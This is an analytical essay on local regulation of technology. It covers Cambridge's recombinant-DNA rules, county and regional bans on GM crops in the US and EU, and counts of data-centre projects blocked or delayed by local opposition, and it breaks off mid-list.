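By then the industry was beginning to find local rules useful. A laboratory could cost four times as much as ordinary office space and was hard to convert to anything else. Venture capitalists wanted their money to pay for scientists, so companies needed bank loans for the buildings, but banks were reluctant to lend to firms with no products and years of losses. Public opposition added to the risk because it could delay a building or leave it empty. Lenders and landlords therefore asked the Cambridge committee for proof that a company had been through the city's safety approval process.

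The Massachusetts Biotechnology Council, a trade group founded by eleven companies in 1984, later promoted local rules itself. In the early 1990s it offered towns a model ordinance based largely on Cambridge's. The model gave decisions to the local board of health rather than to public hearings, so residents had fewer chances to stop a project. In 2009 the council began rating communities from bronze to platinum on their readiness for biotechnology, and the clearest way to reach platinum was to pass a Cambridge-style ordinance. Boncore (2022), in *Proposed biosafety ordinance would improve economic opportunity in Lynn*, used that rating to argue for such an ordinance.

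Scheffler counts about ninety communities in Greater Boston with rDNA rules by 2024. Many of the later rules were meant to attract development, so the growing number of ordinances does not show that local control kept tightening for almost fifty years.

### Did the rules anchor the industry?

Scheffler goes further and argues that local regulation enabled commercial biotechnology to grow in Greater Boston. Feldman and Lowe make a similar argument about Cambridge. Some of the people involved agree. Phillip Sharp, a co-founder of Biogen, told GBH News in 2026 that settled rules "took away a lot of uncertainty". David Clem, who was a city councillor in 1976 and later a major developer of laboratory buildings, said the rules were the reason Cambridge became "the go-to place". But both men were looking back after fifty years and had profited greatly from the industry.

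Biogen's papers are better evidence, because executives wrote them for one another while they were choosing a site. They support a modest version of the claim, that Biogen wanted to be in or very near Cambridge because of the universities, and the rules then helped Cambridge beat Somerville and Malden. Without an ordinance, Biogen might well have faced another dispute in Cambridge like the one in 1976, but nothing in the papers suggests that it would have left the Boston area. Genetics Institute insisted on being 15 minutes from Harvard, which also suggests that the universities kept firms in the area.

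Comparison with California weakens the stronger claim. Genentech, the best-known early biotechnology company, chose industrial South San Francisco because it feared further demands for regulation in places such as Berkeley, where people had marched against cloning. Cetus, based in Berkeley, put its rDNA laboratories in neighbouring Emeryville for much the same reason. When Emeryville also passed rules, Cetus stayed and hoped that the city would not enforce them. The Bay Area became one of the two main centres of the early industry even though its companies tried to avoid local regulation, so strict rules were not necessary for a cluster to form.

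The rules were not enough to attract companies either. Lowe and Feldman (2008), in *Constructing entrepreneurial advantage*, found that Berkeley and Cambridge had adopted identical ordinances but that scientists and entrepreneurs viewed them in opposite ways. Lowe and Feldman attribute the difference to how the two cities adopted and carried out their rules, particularly how far they involved and educated their citizens. This is plausible, since Cambridge's review board won praise from both sides. But a simpler explanation, which may account for much of the difference, is that a strict but settled rule attracts companies mainly when the alternatives are unpredictable. A company that disliked Berkeley's rules could find more lenient towns nearby, while one that disliked Cambridge's found hostility in Somerville and Mission Hill.

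Krimsky doubted that the local rules mattered for long. In his 1982 history of the controversy, he concluded that national events had quickly overtaken the local debates, as scientists came to regard rDNA as safe and the federal government left its oversight to them. The accidental repeal of Cambridge's ordinance supports him, as does Clem's description of what the council had actually done, which was to ban P4 work and apply the NIH standards to privately funded research. Scheffler replies that this view comes from watching universities, although companies soon accounted for at least 95% of rDNA use. The two positions are compatible, because NIH largely decided which experiments were acceptable, while local governments influenced where companies could build and how soon they could open.

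Other things were drawing companies to Cambridge. In 1980 Massachusetts voters limited property taxes, which gave cities a strong reason to court commercial development. Cambridge also had dozens of acres across the street from Biogen, cleared for a NASA headquarters that was never built. In The Metropole's *David Clem* (2023), Scheffler himself describes a wider return of science-based business to cities, as companies began to value being close to one another and to universities. These changes all came at about the same time as the 1981 ordinance, so the history of one region is not enough to separate their effects from the ordinance's.

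Cambridge is a counterexample to the claim that strict local regulation always drives an industry out. According to Cambridge Day, 130 companies now hold permits for biological research there. The archives also show that at least one company counted settled rules as an advantage, although two-thirds of companies in a 1990 survey worried that local regulation would be an obstacle. Comparing more Massachusetts towns would not easily show how much the rules mattered. Many of the later towns adopted rules to attract biotechnology, so the industry's presence may reflect a town's wish for it rather than the effect of the rules.

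People who wanted to stop the research gained the least. Vellucci lost the vote on a complete ban, and every place that considered keeping rDNA out in 1976 or 1981 ended up regulating it instead. Jonathan King, an MIT biologist who testified about the dangers in 1976, told GBH News that the rules had not stopped his colleagues from becoming millionaires and billionaires. He said the rules were a step forward for public and workplace safety, although he would have liked them to be stronger.

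## Comparing places: GMO-free zones in American counties and European regions

Several American counties banned GM crops outright, as Cambridge's mayor had tried and failed to do with rDNA research. Yet by 2016 GM varieties made up more than 90% of the maize, soybeans and cotton grown in the United States. In the European Union (EU), a region that tried to pass a similar ban lost in court, but European farmers grow almost no GM crops. The companies and arguments were much the same on both continents, but higher levels of government behaved very differently.

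### County votes in California

Mendocino County, a wine-growing area north of San Francisco, was the first county to vote on a ban, in March 2004. Its Measure H made it unlawful to "propagate, cultivate, raise, or grow" GM organisms in the county, as quoted by the campaign group Beyond Pesticides. Shops could still sell processed food with GM ingredients. With 97% of precincts counted, 14,384 votes (56%) were in favour and 11,148 against, according to Fox News' *Northern Calif. Votes to Ban Genetically Modified Foods*. Organic vintners and farmers had pushed for the ban, and some in the wine trade expected a GMO-free label to help sales.

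CropLife America, a trade group for companies such as Monsanto and DuPont, spent more than $600,000 against the measure, according to Decanter's *Mendocino bans GM crops*. That was about $13 for each of the county's 47,000 registered voters (Las Vegas Sun's *Mendocino County votes to ban biotech crops* (2004)) and $54 for each "no" vote. Mendocino can't have been worth that as a market, since nobody sold a GM wine grape. A seed company can ignore a ban in one county out of fifty but has to worry if bans spread. The group's spokesman, Allen Noe, was worried about the precedent and told Decanter that if every county started to regulate, "the industry would grind to a halt".

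County bans spread unevenly. Trinity County adopted a ban in August 2004 and Marin County voters approved one in November, while voters in Butte, San Luis Obispo and Humboldt counties rejected bans, as the Sierra Club's *Northern California mixed on GMO bans* reported. The Humboldt result is misleading, because the measure contained a drafting error and some of its supporters asked people to vote against it. Humboldt later adopted a ban, as did Santa Cruz.

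Sonoma County, which borders Mendocino and also grows wine, rejected a ban in November 2005 by 90,658 votes to 73,670, according to Ballotpedia's *Sonoma County "Genetically Engineered Organism Nuisance Abatement Ordinance", Measure M (November 2005)*. McCarthy (2006), in *Why Sonoma County’s Measure M Failed*, suggests that Mendocino's victory may have caused Sonoma's defeat, which is plausible because the measure's opponents now had warning. If so, one county's ban can make the next less likely, at least for a while. Sonoma voted again in November 2016 and approved a ban by 56% to 44%, according to the unofficial count in KQED's *GMO Crops Headed for Ban in Sonoma County*. That brought the number of California counties with bans to six out of 58 in twelve years.

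### The states take the power back

Mendocino voters had already banned the aerial spraying of pesticides in the 1970s, but the state soon overrode them, according to a local newspaper story reposted as Scoop's *US County Bans GE Crops*.

This time other states acted first. The Pew Initiative on Food and Biotechnology's *State Legislative Activity Related to Agricultural Biotechnology in 2005-2006* (2007) counted sixteen bills in those two years to stop local governments from regulating seeds or GM crops. Nine became law, in Georgia, Idaho, Indiana, Iowa, Kansas, Michigan, North Dakota, Oklahoma and West Virginia. Pew attributes the bills to legislators' concern about local rules, most notably those of Mendocino, Trinity, Marin and Santa Cruz. California's bill died without a Senate floor vote.

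The first change in higher law that the Californian bans helped to bring about was a loss of local power in other states. Counties in Iowa and Indiana lost the right to ban GM crops because four Californian counties with little at stake had done so. Iowa and Indiana are in the middle of the maize and soybean belt, where a county ban would have covered a large amount of GM crop.

By August 2017, 29 states had such laws, according to Mother Jones' *29 States Just Banned Laws About Seeds* (2017). The count includes California, which had by then repealed its law. Mother Jones also traces nearly all the laws to a 2013 model bill from the American Legislative Exchange Council (ALEC), in which companies and state legislators draft bills together. But the nine states that acted in 2005 and 2006 cannot have copied a 2013 bill. Oregon's 2013 law opens with almost the same findings as the model bill,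 ALEC's *Pre-emption of Local Agriculture Laws Act*, but ALEC may have copied Oregon, since the model bill refers to "the Legislative Assembly", Oregon's name for its legislature.

The case for these laws was partly practical. A Montana farmer, Don Steinbeisser, testified that many growers have fields in more than one county and would struggle to follow different rules in each. The Texas Farm Bureau's legislative director argued that the state had scientific expertise that local governments lacked. Critics replied that a state legislature will not act on a problem confined to one district. They also objected to the laws' breadth. The Texas bill covered both seeds and "cultivating plants grown from seed", and campaigners had to win an amendment to protect local limits on water use.

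A sympathetic state legislature can restore local power, as California's did. The California Legislature (2014) barred new local rules on plants, crops or seeds from January 2015 unless the state's agriculture secretary consented, but left older ordinances in place. It repealed the bar in September 2016, according to *A Win for Locals* by the Center for Food Safety, a campaign group, and Sonoma voted two months later.

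### Two Oregon counties and one date

Jackson and Josephine, neighbouring counties in southern Oregon, both approved bans on genetically engineered crops in May 2014. Jackson's passed with 66% of the vote, 40,201 to 20,809, according to Ballotpedia's *Jackson County Genetically Modified Organism Ban, Measure 15-119 (May 2014)*. Opponents had raised more than $900,000, mostly from outside the state (PBS's *Oregonian county voters ban genetically engineered crops*), and supporters had raised about $412,000. Josephine, a conservative county, approved its ban by 58% to 42%.

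Voters in the two counties wanted much the same thing, but only Jackson's ban survived, because it had got on the ballot before the state legislature acted. The Oregon Legislative Assembly's *Senate Bill 863* (2013) reserved the regulation of seeds to the state, on the ground that a "patchwork of local regulations" would harm the seed industry. It exempted any measure that had qualified for a county ballot by 31 January 2013 and that voters then approved on 20 May 2014. Jackson's campaigners had handed in their signatures on 2 January 2013, and legislators wrote the exemption for them. Josephine's campaigners started too late to qualify. A court blocked their ban, and an appeals court upheld the block, as Davis Wright Tremaine's *Oregon appeals court keeps blocking county's GMO ban* (2017) reports.

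Two farms that grew GM alfalfa, a perennial fodder crop, then sued, asking the court to strike down Jackson's ban or award them $4.2 million. They relied on Oregon's right-to-farm law, which stops local governments from treating ordinary farming practices as a nuisance. Texas A&M AgriLife's *Oregon Farmers Growing GMO Alfalfa Lose Right to Farm Claim* (2015) reports that the federal judge rejected this argument because the law is meant to protect farms from new suburban neighbours who dislike noise and smells. It makes an exception for farming that damages someone else's commercial crop, and the ban was meant to prevent such damage from GM pollen and seed. The judge also found that legislators had intended Jackson's measure to stand.

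The ban took effect in June 2015, while the question of compensation was still open. The county and the farmers settled that December. Growers who signed the agreement could keep the GM crops at issue in the lawsuit, which they had planted before the ban, for up to eight years or until the end of the crop's life.

Syngenta, a Swiss seed company, had more to lose than the alfalfa farmers. It grew GM sugar beet seed on more than twenty small plots in the county and shipped it elsewhere to produce much of the commercial seed that American beet farmers buy. This gave Jackson leverage over the industry that Mendocino never had. Syngenta's spokesman said the company would obey the ban (AgroPages' *Syngenta to comply with Jackson County GMO crops ban*). But nearly all the sugar beet American farmers planted continued to be GM. Growers in Oregon's Willamette Valley, further north, already produced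 sugar beet seed, and the 2013 law prevented counties there from banning it.

### How Maui's ban failed in court

A county ban could have hurt the industry most in Hawaii. Crops grow there all year, so a company can test and multiply new varieties faster than on the mainland. Monsanto and Agrigenetics, both suppliers of GM seed, owned or leased thousands of acres in Maui County, where they ran field trials and grew seed for farmers around the world. Monsanto employed about 1,000 people on Maui, Molokai and Oahu, according to Agri-Pulse's *Circuit court nixes Hawaiian counties' GE bans*.

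In Hawaii, the Kauai and Hawaii County councils adopted ordinances, and Maui's voters narrowly approved a citizens' initiative in November 2014. Monsanto, Dow AgroSciences and Syngenta spent more than $6.9 million fighting the three counties' rules, according to Mother Jones. Maui's measure was labelled a temporary moratorium, but it would last until two-thirds of the county council voted to change it, after a study of health and environmental effects and a public hearing. Fines started at $10,000 a day and rose to $50,000.

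No one ever enforced the measure. Its supporters sued eight days after the vote to have it declared lawful, its opponents sued the following day, and a magistrate judge suspended it the week after. Maui's mayor and council had opposed the measure, and the county took no position in the appeal, so the sponsors had to defend it. The U.S. Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit, which covers Hawaii, decided the case in November 2016.

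In *Atay v. County of Maui* (2016), the Ninth Circuit first considered whether the initiative's sponsors could appeal. Sponsoring an initiative does not give anyone the right to defend it in federal court. But two of the appellants were organic farmers who said that GM pollen and drifting pesticides threatened their sales, and the judges accepted this as a harm to the farmers themselves.

The court then divided GM plants into those that the federal government still regulates and those that it has released for general sale. A federal law, the Plant Protection Act, overrides a local rule when three conditions hold:

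1. The rule regulates the movement of plants in interstate commerce.
2. Its purpose is to control a plant pest or noxious weed, or to keep one out.
3. The U.S. Department of Agriculture already regulates the plant as a pest or weed.

Maui's ban met all three conditions for plants still in field trials. The Act counts releasing a plant into the environment as "movement", and seed blown from a trial plot may cross state lines. The ban's stated purpose was to stop GM plants from spreading. The third condition covered even maize, which is not itself a pest. Scientists make nearly all GM plants with the help of *Agrobacterium*, a soil bacterium on the department's list of plant pests, and the department treats a plant made this way as a pest until it has evidence to the contrary. The ban's supporters objected that they were worried about contamination and pesticides, not pest damage as the department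 defines it. The judges answered that a county's motive made no difference if it was trying to control the same plants.

The court held that federal law did not override local bans on crops already on the market. It rejected the seed companies' argument that such bans frustrated Congress's aim of encouraging trade in safe plants. Congress had specified which local rules it wanted to override, and these were not among them. The department loses its authority over a crop when it releases the crop, and it has no power to deal with the economic harm that GM pollen may do to other farmers. The court found nothing in the Act to suggest that Congress wanted to stop local governments from filling that gap.

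State law invalidated the rest of the ban. Hawaii's courts strike down a local rule if the state already regulates the subject comprehensively and the legislature meant state regulation to be exclusive. Hawaii has five chapters of law on harmful plants, covering imports, sales, transport and eradication. None of them mentions GM crops, but the judges held that this did not matter because the state's agriculture department had the power to restrict GM crops if it found them harmful. The same court struck down Kauai's ordinance under state law and Hawaii County's under both state and federal law (Gravel2Gavel's *9th Circuit Holds Hawaii County Ordinances Regulating Genetically-Engineered Plants and Cultivation*; a short unpublished ruling by the Ninth Circuit (2016)).

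The ruling was a smaller defeat for counties elsewhere than for Maui. In a western state whose own law does not prevent it, a county may ban GM crops that are on the market, as the Californian bans do, but it may not ban field trials of plants that the federal government still regulates. The seed companies needed Hawaii most for field trials, so the federal part of the ruling would have protected much of their business even if no state law had applied.

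Massachusetts judges had reached the opposite conclusion in the Arthur D. Little case. A local government's chances depend heavily on how its state's courts interpret the legislature's silence.

### Did the bans cover any GM crops?

The Ninth Circuit cites the Department of Agriculture as reporting that more than 90% of US maize, soybeans and cotton was genetically modified (GM) in 2016. In 2004, the year of the Mendocino vote, the department put the shares at 47% for maize, 85% for soybeans and 76% for cotton. The county bans therefore coincided with the rise of GM maize from about half the national crop to nearly all of it.

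Most of the bans could not have slowed this, because they applied to places that grew other things. Mendocino and Sonoma are known for wine, Marin for dairy farms and Trinity for forest. The Press Democrat's *Sonoma County voters pass Measure M, ban on GMOs* reported that nobody was sure whether Sonoma had any GM crops when it voted in 2016. Supporters presented the ban as a way to prevent future planting. A comparison of GM acreage in counties with and without bans would therefore mostly show what farmers grew before the bans.

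Jackson and Maui counties are the exceptions. Companies were using land in both to develop or produce seed, so they spent heavily to oppose the bans. Maui's ban never took effect, but Jackson's did, with an exemption for alfalfa already planted. Oregon's statutes still protected Jackson's ban in early 2026 (Public.Law's *Chapter 633*).

Campaign groups told the Ninth Circuit that states and localities had adopted more than 130 laws and rules on GM crops, but that number is nearly useless for judging how far they constrained the technology.

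Judging the bans only by national acreage would be unfair, though, because many of the farmers behind them wanted to protect their own sales. In Jackson County, one grower said nearby GM crops made it impossible to save chard seed and sell it as organic. The manager of a large conventional farm put its losses at $250,000 after Japan and South Korea stopped buying American wheat in 2013 because of unapproved GM plants. A ban that keeps GM pollen out of a narrow valley may be worth a lot to seed growers there, even if it has no effect on the industry.

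### Vermont's label

Vermont tried to regulate food products rather than farming. In 2014 it passed a law requiring labels, from 1 July 2016, on food produced with genetic engineering. Vermont is a state, so this was not strictly local action, but with about 0.2% of the country's population it had no more weight in the food market than a large county.

Large food companies that wanted to keep selling in Vermont had to change their packaging or their distribution, and changing the packaging everywhere was cheaper than treating one small state separately. General Mills and Campbell Soup, among others, announced that they would label their products nationwide. No planting ban had an effect like this, because a seed company that could not sell in Mendocino could sell its seed elsewhere.

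Industry responded by going to Congress. On 29 July 2016, four weeks after Vermont's rule took effect, President Obama signed a federal labelling law that overrode it and every other state labelling rule. The federal law requires companies to disclose GM ingredients in all fifty states, but it is weaker than Vermont's rule because it lets them use a code that shoppers scan instead of words on the packet. The Center for Food Safety saw the law as a defeat, though it noted that counties remain free to ban planting. Congress thus overrode the labelling rules, which threatened the whole national market, but left planting bans to the states.

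### Europe's regions lose their case

The EU authorises GM crops centrally, and in principle farmers may then plant them in any member country. A region that wants to forbid planting has to find an exception.

In 2002 Upper Austria, one of Austria's nine provinces, drafted a law to ban GM seed and GM animals from its territory. The Austrian government then asked the European Commission, the EU's executive, to allow it. The EU treaty permitted such an exception to common rules only if a country had new scientific evidence about protecting the environment and the problem was specific to that country and had arisen after the rules were adopted. Austria argued that the province's many small and organic farms could not coexist with GM crops. The European Food Safety Authority, the EU's scientific adviser, found no new evidence, and the Commission refused the request in September 2003.

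Austria and Upper Austria lost in the EU's lower court in 2005 and again in the European Court of Justice in September 2007. The judges saw nothing peculiar to the province, because other parts of Europe also had small and organic farms. Under that test, each region's case became weaker as more regions shared its concern.

Within two months of the Commission's refusal, Upper Austria, Tuscany and eight other regions formed a network of GMO-free regions, which had more than sixty members by 2015. Most members had no legal power to ban an authorised crop, but they could keep it off public land, promote GMO-free food labels and lobby their national governments. Many of their GMO-free declarations were little more than statements of policy.

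### The opt-out and what farmers grow now

In March 2015 the EU changed the rule that had blocked Upper Austria's ban. Directive 2015/412 gives countries two ways to keep out a GM crop that the EU has authorised or is about to authorise. A government can ask the company, through the Commission, to leave all or part of the country out of the authorisation, and the company has 30 days to respond. If the company refuses, or the crop is already authorised, the government can ban it on grounds such as land use, farm policy, economic effects or the wish to keep other products free of GM material. The government does not need new scientific evidence, but the ban must not contradict the EU's assessment of environmental risk.

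Governments had until 3 October 2015 to use a quicker version of the first route for crops already authorised or awaiting authorisation. Seventeen countries did so, among them France, Germany, Italy, Poland and Austria. National governments also forwarded requests from four regions: Wallonia in Belgium, and Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland in the United Kingdom, then an EU member. The companies did not object, as they had little to protect: Monsanto had announced in 2013 that it would withdraw most of its applications to grow new GM crops in the EU.

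European farmers grow one GM crop, a Monsanto maize called MON810 that resists a stem-boring caterpillar. Nearly all of it is in Spain, with a little in Portugal. The two countries planted about 112,000 hectares in 2019, roughly 1% of the EU's maize, and the area has since fallen.

Europe did, then, constrain the planting of GM crops. But European farmers feed their animals tens of millions of tonnes of imported soy a year, most of it GM and grown in the Americas. The EU authorises these imports separately, and the opt-out doesn't cover them. The area planted with GM crops worldwide rose from about 81 million hectares in 2004 to 190 million in 2019, according to ISAAA, an organisation that promotes agricultural biotechnology. Some research also left Europe. The German company BASF moved the headquarters of its plant biotechnology business to North Carolina in 2012, saying that Europe did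 not accept the technology.

### What the 2026 rules leave of the opt-out

The opt-out will soon cover fewer plants. The European Parliament's *Plants obtained by certain new genomic techniques and their food and feed* (2026) records the 17 June 2026 vote approving a separate regime for plants made with newer methods such as gene editing, which change a plant's own DNA at a chosen point or add genes from plants it could have bred with. According to the European Commission, the regulation entered into force on 16 July 2026 and will apply from 17 July 2028. Until then, the old GMO rules govern these plants.

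The EU regulation sorts plants made with new genomic techniques into two groups. NGT-1 plants have limited changes that conventional breeding could also have produced. Once the authorities have verified that a plant belongs in this group, they treat it much like a conventional one. Plants engineered to tolerate herbicides cannot qualify as NGT-1. NGT-2 plants have more complex changes and still need the same risk assessment, authorisation and labelling as other GMOs, as the European Commission's *New genomic techniques* explains. Governments may restrict or ban the growing of NGT-2 plants but not NGT-1 plants, according to Wikifarmer's *EU adopts new genomic technique rules, splitting gene-edited plants into two categories*.

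MON810 carries a gene from a bacterium, so it stays under the old law and the existing opt-outs continue. But a company that gene-edits a wheat variety to resist drought may soon be able to sell it in Upper Austria even if the province or the Austrian government objects. Verfassungsblog's *New Genomic Techniques in Food and Feed* (2026), a legal commentary, calls the regulation the most radical change in EU rules on GMOs in three decades. The large seed companies had wanted something like it for years. AgNavigator's *EU embraces ‘product-based’ gene editing rules* (2026) expects campaigners to turn next to national restrictions on NGT-2 crops. Like a county ban in Oregon, the regional opt-out lasts only as long as a higher legislature allows it, and the EU narrowed it after eleven years.

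### Why Europe turned out differently

Part of the explanation is that the two systems have different defaults. In the United States, farmers may plant a GM crop anywhere once the Department of Agriculture has released it, so opponents have to win a new ban in each place. In the EU, a GM crop stays illegal until the authorities approve it, so opponents gain from every delay. From 1998 to 2004 the EU approved no new GM crops for planting, because a group of governments had said they would block them. In February 2014, 19 of the 28 member countries voted against another GM maize. This fell short of the weighted majority needed to reject it, but the Commission still didn't approve it.

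European regions also had allies in national governments, which American counties never had. Austria banned MON810 in 1999, and Hungary, France and Germany later did the same under an emergency clause in EU law. When the Commission tried to make Austria and Hungary lift their bans in 2009, 22 of the 27 governments voted against the proposal. An American county that sought help from its state government was more likely to face a preemption bill. Oregon's Jackson County got an exemption and California reversed its preemption law, but 28 other states kept theirs.

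Shoppers and supermarkets also mattered, and they had an influence before the regions did. The British chain Iceland removed GM ingredients from its own-brand food in 1998, and Tesco, Sainsbury's, Carrefour and others followed within about a year. EU law requires labels on GM food, so manufacturers that used GM ingredients had to tell customers who did not want them. When traces of unapproved GM rice turned up in the American supply in 2006, the price dropped sharply and American farmers lost money, partly because of what a court called "the European aversion" to GM food. American shoppers had no such labels until much later, and voters in Oregon and Colorado rejected statewide labelling in 2014 after heavy spending by the industry (National Geographic (2014)).

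The strength of the seed industry is only a limited explanation for the difference, because Europe also had large companies with an interest in GM crops. Syngenta is Swiss, and Bayer and BASF are German, but they had few customers for GM seed in Europe. In both places, the side that was established first was very hard to displace. By 2004 most American soybean and cotton farmers were already planting GM seed, and their Farm Bureaus lobbied for the preemption laws. Few European farmers outside Spain had ever grown a GM crop, so few would miss it.

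### How much credit the regions deserve

The EU would very likely still grow little GM maize if its regions had never organised. The supermarkets had acted, governments had frozen approvals and Austria had banned MON810 before the regional network existed. Luxembourg, Malta and Cyprus, which have no significant regional governments, also opted out of GM cultivation in 2015.

In Spain, the Basque Country was a founding member of the network of GMO-free regions, and Asturias also declared itself GMO-free. But the national government supported GM maize, and Spain became the EU's largest grower by far. Farmers planted it mainly in Aragon and Catalonia, where the caterpillar it resists does the most damage. The declarations came from northern regions that had less use for the crop, much as the Californian bans came from counties that grew grapes.

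The regions have a better claim to credit for some of the law. The reasons the 2015 directive allows for a ban, such as land use and farm policy, are close to the ones Upper Austria had wanted to rely on, and its lawsuit had shown that the existing exception was almost impossible to use. The directive also lets a government exclude part of its territory. Scotland and Wallonia kept GM crops out this way, while England and Flanders did not ask to be excluded. But the Commission had its own motive for proposing the change, which was to get governments to stop voting against a crop for the whole EU once they could ban it at home. Governments kept voting against GM crops, and the EU has not authorised a new one for planting since.

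## Project counts and industry totals: how much data-centre building has been stopped, and whether AI has slowed

Local opposition to data centres is easier to measure than the effect of GM crop bans, because counties that passed those bans often had no GM crops. Data-centre developers have usually announced a site, a size and a price by the time a dispute begins, so researchers can add up the projects that met local opposition. The totals come to tens of billions of dollars a quarter, but they are based on announced plans, and the industry announces far more than it builds.

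### What the trackers count

The most widely quoted totals come from Data Center Watch, a project of 10a Labs, which does research for AI companies. Its first report, *$64 billion of data center projects have been blocked or delayed*, covers about two years to March 2025. The researchers searched local news, government filings, petitions and social media in 28 states and listed 16 projects disrupted amid local opposition. They classed six, worth about $18 billion, as blocked and ten, worth about $46 billion, as delayed.

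The group counts a project as "blocked" if a local authority refused permission or the developer withdrew because of opposition, and as "delayed" if the timetable slipped but the developer is still seeking approval. If a developer revives a blocked project, the group reclassifies it as delayed. If the developer instead proposes a similar project nearby, the group counts it separately and the original stays on the blocked list.

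Later totals are larger. Data Center Watch's *Q3-Q4 2025 UPDATE* gives two figures for the value of projects blocked or delayed in 2025, $156 billion and $152 billion. A few very large projects can swing these totals, and Data Center Watch estimated $98 billion for the second quarter of 2025 alone. Its *Q1 2026* summary gives at least 75 projects worth about $130 billion. *Data center hate is snowballing* (Rogelberg, 2026) reports that the number of opposition groups rose from 396 to 833 in that quarter and that they were active in 49 states. The number of groups barely grew in the second quarter, when Data Center Watch counted 843 of them and 45 affected projects worth $68 billion, according to TechSpot's *AI data center boom hits growing resistance* (2026).

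Other trackers leave delays out. Heatmap Pro, a data service, found that local opposition caused two cancellations in 2023, six in 2024 and 25 in 2025, according to Uptime Institute's *Data center cancellations on the rise as public opposition grows* (2026). Fortune (2026) reported more than 20 in the first quarter of 2026. *Data center cancellations in Q3 doubled* (Johnson, 2026) reports that Relae, a climate consultancy, counted 16 in the third quarter, up from seven a year earlier. *Data center cancellations double* (McLaren, 2026) puts the investment halted that quarter at $64 billion, which matches Data Center Watch's first total only by coincidence.

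| Period | Tracker | Outcome counted | Projects | Announced size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two years to March 2025 | Data Center Watch | Blocked or delayed | 16 | $64 billion |
| 2025 | Data Center Watch | Blocked or delayed | At least 48 | $156 billion |
| 2025 | Heatmap Pro | Cancelled | 25 | 4.7 gigawatts (GW) |
| January to March 2026 | Data Center Watch | Blocked or delayed | At least 75 | $130 billion |
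| April to June 2026 | Data Center Watch | Blocked or delayed | 45 | $68 billion |
| July to September 2026 | Relae | Stopped | 16 | $64 billion |

These rows can't be added together, because the first two overlap and a project that was delayed in March and cancelled in May could appear in two quarters.

The drop from 75 projects to 45 may not mean that opposition weakened. Data Center Watch's *Briefing 09/24/2026* (2026) describes governments adopting restrictions before any developer has applied. Trackers don't include projects that were never proposed, so their counts leave out any that these restrictions deterred.

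TechSpot also reports that the 45 projects made up more than half of the large developments the group began tracking in that quarter. The group finds projects partly through news stories and petitions, which makes it more likely to notice disputed projects, so this share does not show how likely a typical data centre is to run into trouble.

### Inside the first $64 billion

Data Center Watch published a full list of projects with its first report, so its headline figure of $64 billion can be checked. Only 28% of that amount was blocked, and nearly four-fifths of the blocked amount came from one project, a $14 billion proposal near Phoenix, Arizona. The developer, Tract, withdrew it in May 2024 after residents opposed the rezoning. Three months later, Tract announced a similar project nearby, this time with the mayor's support.

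Without Tract's project, the blocked total falls to $3.8 billion. That includes a $500 million data centre in Henrico County, Virginia, whose developer returned in February 2025 and proposed a smaller building on the same site. By the group's definition, that project should count as delayed. The other four blocked projects were worth $3.3 billion, or about 5% of the headline figure.

The delayed projects vary even more. The Digital Gateway, a pair of campuses in Prince William County, Virginia, accounts for $24.7 billion, more than half of the delayed total. Opponents were challenging its approval in court. At the other extreme, a developer in Santa Clara, California, lost about five months between the planning commission's refusal and the city council's approval. The list values that project at $79 million, which is what the developer paid for the property, so announced values can be too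 low as well as too high. A $3 billion project in Powhatan County, Virginia, already had the county's approval. Three other delayed projects have no published value.

Olivia Wang, an analyst at the data firm Sightline Climate, told E&E News that delays are often the clearest public sign that a development is dead (Hiar 2026, *Data center construction delays grow*). For example, Compass, one of the Digital Gateway's two developers, had withdrawn from Prince William County by June 2026.

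For early 2026, the public summary gives only the combined figure of $130 billion. Fortune counted more than twenty cancellations in the same three months, which suggests that over a quarter of the 75 affected projects were cancelled, but the two counts may not cover the same projects.

Exponent (2025), an engineering consultancy, made a different criticism of the first report, saying that several large projects on the blocked list had faced no local opposition and that their developers had simply filed similar proposals nearby. But all six entries on the list, including Tract's, describe objections from residents, and Exponent appears to have misread the rule about nearby proposals. Exponent also pointed out, more convincingly, that permitting procedures and changes in regulation caused delays too. Data Center Watch had itself warned that blaming opposition alone "oversimplifies a complex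 landscape".

### Proposals that might never have been built

A more damaging criticism is that many of the cancelled projects were unlikely to happen anyway. Latitude Media (2026) reports that developers often announce several projects in parallel to see which can get permits and electricity fastest. Suppose a company needs one $2 billion data centre and proposes it in five counties. If four refuse, a tracker could record $8 billion of blocked investment even though the company still builds the one it needed.

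Requests for grid connections indicate the scale of this speculation. Knuhtsen, Barkin and Eliahou Ontiveros (2026), of the research firm SemiAnalysis, report in *Stop Saying Half of 2026 US Datacenter Capacity Is Canceled* that large customers, most of them data centres, had asked the Texas grid operator for more than 410 GW by April 2026. The grid's record demand is about 85 GW. They classify 311 GW of the requested power as "phantom".

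They treat a project as likely to go ahead once it has at least two of three things: land, power and permits. By their account, nearly all the projects that local opponents have stopped were at an earlier stage, with no equipment ordered and no grid connection agreement. Developers also learn to avoid public defeats by withdrawing before a vote, so that other counties have no refusal to cite. They then move to a friendlier place, change the design or choose land that needs fewer approvals. If a company cancels a serious project, the manufacturers of its transformers give its place in the queue to the next buyer.

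Knuhtsen and colleagues dismiss moratoria too. Four Indiana counties that had adopted them had no data centres and no advanced proposals. Maine, where the governor vetoed a statewide ban, had less than 5 megawatts planned.

But their argument is about data centres due to open in 2026, which local restrictions adopted that year could hardly have affected. They themselves note that a project can take more than four years from land purchase to completion. If the restrictions reduce building, the effect should appear mainly from about 2028, when the early-stage projects of 2026 would have opened. Its size will depend on how many of those projects were serious rather than speculative.

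Some large projects also fail for reasons unrelated to local opposition. OpenAI and Oracle dropped a plan to expand a Texas campus from 1.2 GW to 2 GW after disputes over financing and repeated changes in OpenAI's forecasts of its needs. Meta immediately showed interest in the site, according to Sightline Climate (2026).

### What the industry was building meanwhile

JLL, a property firm, estimated that more than 35 GW of data centres were under construction in North America at the end of 2025 (GlobeSt (2026)). JLL's *Data center demand exceeds expectations* put the figure at 66 GW by the middle of 2026, with customers already committed to 95% of it. JLL also says that the market "absorbed" 25 GW in the first half of 2026. Much of this must be capacity reserved in buildings still under construction, since the data centres that opened worldwide in all of 2025 totalled less than 6 GW.

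Another property firm, CBRE, covers only the eight main North American markets. It recorded the one recent fall in construction, from 6.35 GW at the end of 2024 to 5.99 GW a year later, the first since 2020. CBRE attributes the fall to power-related delays, while The Real Deal (2026) linked it to electricity supply and local pushback. CBRE (2026) then reported a rise of 24.8% in the next six months, to a record 7.48 GW.

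How large the cancellations look depends on the total one compares them with. The 25 projects that Heatmap Pro counted as cancelled in 2025 would have used at least 4.7 GW, as Gizmodo's *Data Center Project Cancellations Quadrupled in 2025 as Locals Fight Back* (2026) reported. This is:

- about 80% of the capacity that opened worldwide that year;
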